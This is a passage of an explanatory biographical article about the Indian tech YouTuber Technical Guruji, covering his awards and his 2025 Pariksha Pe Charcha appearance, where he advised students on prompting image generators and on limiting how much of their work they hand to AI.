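According to the October 2020 encyclopedia entry, he also appeared in the 2019 film, but this is probably a mistake. YouTube had changed the format, and Google's *#YouTubeRewind* (2019) describes the new film as a compilation of the videos and creators that people worldwide had liked and watched most. The tenth and last of its most-watched creators had 1.9 billion views that year, while Technical Guruji had 1.6 billion in total by February 2020. The film's published credits list dozens of channels, including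 some that contributed only a brief clip, but not his. He might still appear briefly in someone else's footage, but viewers can no longer check because YouTube made the Rewind films private in January 2026.

Google's *The best things about 2020 (no, really!)* lists Technical Guruji seventh among the year's top ten creators in India, with CarryMinati first. His was the only channel of the ten that specialised in consumer technology, and most of the others made comedy or gaming videos.

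### The Forbes India list

In February 2020 the business magazine Forbes India put Chaudhary, then 28, on its yearly "30 Under 30" list. Business Insider India's *Social media influencers, start-up founders and sportsmen dominate* (2020) places him and Bam in the category for digital content creators, which Forbes India had just added.

MediaNews4U's *Forbes India Releases 2020 Edition of the ‘Forbes India 30 Under 30’* (2020) describes how the magazine chose its list. Its staff interviewed people in each field, searched databases and press coverage, and invited applications and nominations. They gathered more than 255 names in 17 categories. Experts in each category helped cut these to about 85, and the editorial team debated those before choosing the final 30. Anyone could apply, so being on the initial list meant little, but the later cuts were competitive.

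The magazine judged candidates on the impact of their achievements, their ability to disrupt their field, how far their work could grow and the long-term potential of their ideas. Chaudhary fitted these criteria well, as he had built an audience of 15 million in just over four years by explaining technology in Hindi. But these business criteria didn't cover the accuracy of a reviewer's videos or his independence from phone makers, which Xiaomi's Indian head had questioned a year earlier.

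### The National Creators Award

Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented the Indian government's first National Creators Awards on 8 March 2024 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. Chaudhary won the Tech Creator Award. *National Creators Award*, a page on the government information site Vikaspedia, says the prize was for creators who "demystify technology" and offer reviews and recommendations on new gadgets, which is a fair description of his channel.

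MyGov, the government's platform for public participation, ran the awards. People nominated creators, the organisers screened the nominations, and a public vote and a jury together decided the winners. PMIndia's *PM to present first ever National Creators Award on 8th March*, an announcement from the prime minister's office, reported more than 150,000 nominations and about a million votes. It listed 23 winners in 20 categories, because three people shared the international award and one category had separate prizes for a man and a woman. Chaudhary was the only winner in technology.

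The announcement overstated the public's role when it said that the level of participation showed the award "truly reflects the people's choice". A jury also had a say, and neither government account explains how much its opinion counted. The vote would also have favoured people who were already famous. A million votes over twenty categories is an average of 50,000 each, and Chaudhary had more than 20 million subscribers. If one in 400 of them had voted for him, they would have matched the average for a whole category, but no published count shows how many did.

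PMIndia's *PM acknowledges creators’ contribution in nation-building* records a short exchange on stage between Chaudhary and Modi. Chaudhary credited the Digital India programme with helping his channel, and Modi replied that the world needed to "democratize technology". He gave the example of UPI, the Indian system for sending money instantly between bank accounts by phone, and said it belonged to everyone. Chaudhary described using UPI in Paris and said that Indian solutions could help the world. The conversation was friendly and focused on a government success, and neither man raised a difficult subject.

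The next day, the newspaper Deccan Herald published his reaction in *'This recognition isn't just about me, but for the entire community'* (Jayaraman, 2024). He called the award a celebration of everyone who creates and learns. He said that hearing from Modi had been "a great motivation" and repeated the prime minister's slogan from the ceremony, "create on India, create for the world". He told people starting out that "every idea, every experiment, every failure is a stepping stone towards greatness". His remarks were conventional for a prizewinner and included little about what he planned to do next.

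Naman Deshmukh, who makes Instagram videos on gadgets and finance and teaches subjects such as AI and coding, won the prize for education. Eleven months later, Chaudhary taught AI on the government's programme for students.

### The Pariksha Pe Charcha episode

Pariksha Pe Charcha ("discussion on examinations") is a yearly event in which Modi talks to students about to take their board examinations, the major public exams at Indian schools. It began in February 2018 as a question-and-answer session in a Delhi stadium. For the eighth edition, in 2025, Modi met 36 students in a Delhi park, and the organisers added episodes in which well-known guests gave advice. The actor Deepika Padukone spoke about mental health in the second episode. Chaudhary appeared in the third, broadcast on 13 February, with Radhika Gupta, chief executive of the investment firm Edelweiss Mutual Fund.

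The Ministry of Education's *Technical Guruji and Radhika Gupta participate in 3rd episode* (2025) says that the two guests introduced the basics of AI and machine learning, in which a computer program learns patterns from examples. They also showed practical uses of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and of image generators. Students from Qatar and Kuwait sent in questions about the uses and effects of AI. The ministry put participation in the whole 2025 event at over 50 million, which does not show how many people watched Chaudhary.

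Press accounts agree on the general message but sometimes disagree about who said what. ThePrint's *Use AI wisely, make own decisions*, a report from the news agency PTI, quotes Chaudhary as telling students to "learn to become masters of technology and not slaves". NDTV's *Pariksha Pe Charcha 2025* (2025) quotes Gupta: "We should make tech our slave, not our master." The ministry's summary also credits Gupta with the idea that technology should serve students and not control them. Both guests may well have said it, since the image is common and the two quotations continue differently. Chaudhary went on to say that a student's own intelligence and creativity should come first, while Gupta talked about her love of writing.

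The sources also disagree about who spoke on the growing importance of AI, data science and coding. The Statesman's *Pariksha Pe Charcha* credits Chaudhary, but the ministry and PTI both credit Gupta, who almost certainly made the remarks. The Statesman's article closely follows the ministry's wording, and the sentence after the remarks says that "she" answered a student's question, although the last person mentioned was Chaudhary. The writer probably moved or removed Gupta's name and left the pronoun unchanged.

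NDTV quotes Chaudhary most fully. It calls him a YouTuber without mentioning that he also presented NDTV's technology programme, a small omission in a report about study tips.

### AI charades

The guests used a version of charades to teach students about prompts, the instructions that a user types to an AI system. In charades, which Indians call dumb charades, a player silently acts out a name or title for others to guess. On the programme, students had to make an image generator draw a famous person without naming them. One picture showed A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the scientist who became president of India.

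"This is called 'prompt engineering'," Chaudhary told the students, "and the game of AI is all about the right prompt." An ordinary request can rely mostly on a person's name, because the program has learned to connect it with many pictures of that person. Without the name, the student has to describe what makes the person recognisable. The prompt "an old man" could produce a picture of almost any old man. A description of Kalam would need details such as his long, parted silver hair, and perhaps a rocket in the background for his work on India's space and missile programmes. If the first picture is wrong, the student can see what is missing and add it to the prompt.

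This was a good exercise for beginners because it gave them a quick result and made the cause of a bad one fairly clear. The same skill is useful with a chatbot. Gupta advised students to use AI to divide a syllabus into smaller parts and write practice tests, and said clear, precise prompts mattered most.

But the charades players already know what Kalam looks like, so they can tell at once whether the picture is right. A student who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar chapter of history can't judge the answer so easily, and even a well-written prompt can produce a wrong one. "All about the right prompt" is therefore too strong, and Chaudhary partly corrects it with his other advice in the same episode.

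### An assistant, with the student still doing the thinking

Chaudhary supported students using AI. Careerindia's *Pariksha Pe Charcha 2025* reports that he compared it to a "non-salaried assistant" that could organise a study schedule, summarise notes and help with research. He also recommended study apps, digital notes and online courses, and suggested keeping a to-do list to track exam preparation. He said students could play games for a few minutes as a break.

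His main worry was that people depended too much on technology. He said this had made them forget the phone numbers of their friends and relatives. "We are not losing memory, but we are not utilising it," he explained. He thought this dependence also took away creativity.

Forgetting phone numbers is an everyday example, not proof that technology harms memory. It does most people little harm, because a phone stores numbers more reliably than a brain does. But his distinction between losing an ability and failing to practise it is useful, and it matters more for his audience than for most people. Students in an examination hall have no phones and must rely on what they can remember and work out. AI-summarised notes are little help there unless the students have also learned them.

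He gave students similar advice about phones, urging them to look at the world directly instead of through a screen. "Your eyes are the best cameras," he told them. The advice was unexpected, and more credible, coming from a man whose most popular recent videos are about new iPhones.

Chaudhary told students to check facts against authentic sources and not to rely completely on AI. The reports don't specify which sources he meant. For a student preparing for board exams, the obvious ones would be the textbook, the teacher and the examination board's notices. A second chatbot would be a poor choice because it might have learned the same mistake.

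In the accounts of the episode, he discusses only how students should use AI, not jobs, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) or regulation.

### Limiting the damage

According to NDTV, Chaudhary told students to limit the work they give AI so that "if anything goes wrong, no major damage takes place".

Under his rule, students decide whether to trust a chatbot by considering how bad a mistake would be, which they can usually judge. How often it fails, the usual test of a tool, is harder to judge because a chatbot can be right about one question and wrong about a similar one, and its wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones. If *p* is the chance of a mistake and *D* is the damage it would cause, the average loss is *p* × *D*. Since *p* can't be greater than 1, the average loss can't be greater than *D*. A student who keeps *D* small is therefore safe from serious harm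 without knowing *p*.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a revision timetable and the date of an exam. The chatbot might be equally likely to get either one wrong, but a bad timetable wastes an afternoon, while a wrong date could make the student miss the exam. Under Chaudhary's rule, the student can leave the timetable to the chatbot but not the date.

His advice to check facts lets students use AI for more important work than the rule seems to allow. If the student confirms the date on the examination board's website, they will catch a chatbot's mistake before it does any harm.

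One weakness of the rule is that small mistakes can add up, so students have to consider the damage from all of them together. One false fact on a revision card might lose a student a single mark, but if a student asks for 200 cards and one in ten is wrong, that makes twenty false facts to learn. The rule also doesn't account for reliability, so someone who followed it strictly would refuse help with an important task even from a system that made fewer mistakes than the person it replaced. These weaknesses are acceptable for teenagers who are new to these tools, because the rule is one they can remember and apply.

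Careerindia quotes him differently, as saying that AI should handle only "tasks that do not lead to major dependency or loss of essential skills". These may be two separate remarks or loose versions of the same one, but the rules differ. NDTV's version is about what happens when AI fails, whereas Careerindia's also applies when it succeeds. If a chatbot writes a perfect essay, for example, the student still gets no practice in writing one. Gupta made this point about herself, saying she would rather write an 800-word essay than have AI do it because the work kept her sharp.

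She also said that a student choosing between arts and science could ask AI for a detailed analysis but had to make the choice personally: "You cannot tomorrow think that AI asked me to do this." Chaudhary's rule leads to the same answer, because a bad choice of subjects could do lasting damage. But his rule would let a student leave the choice to an AI system that never gave bad advice, while hers would not, because she holds students responsible for their own lives.
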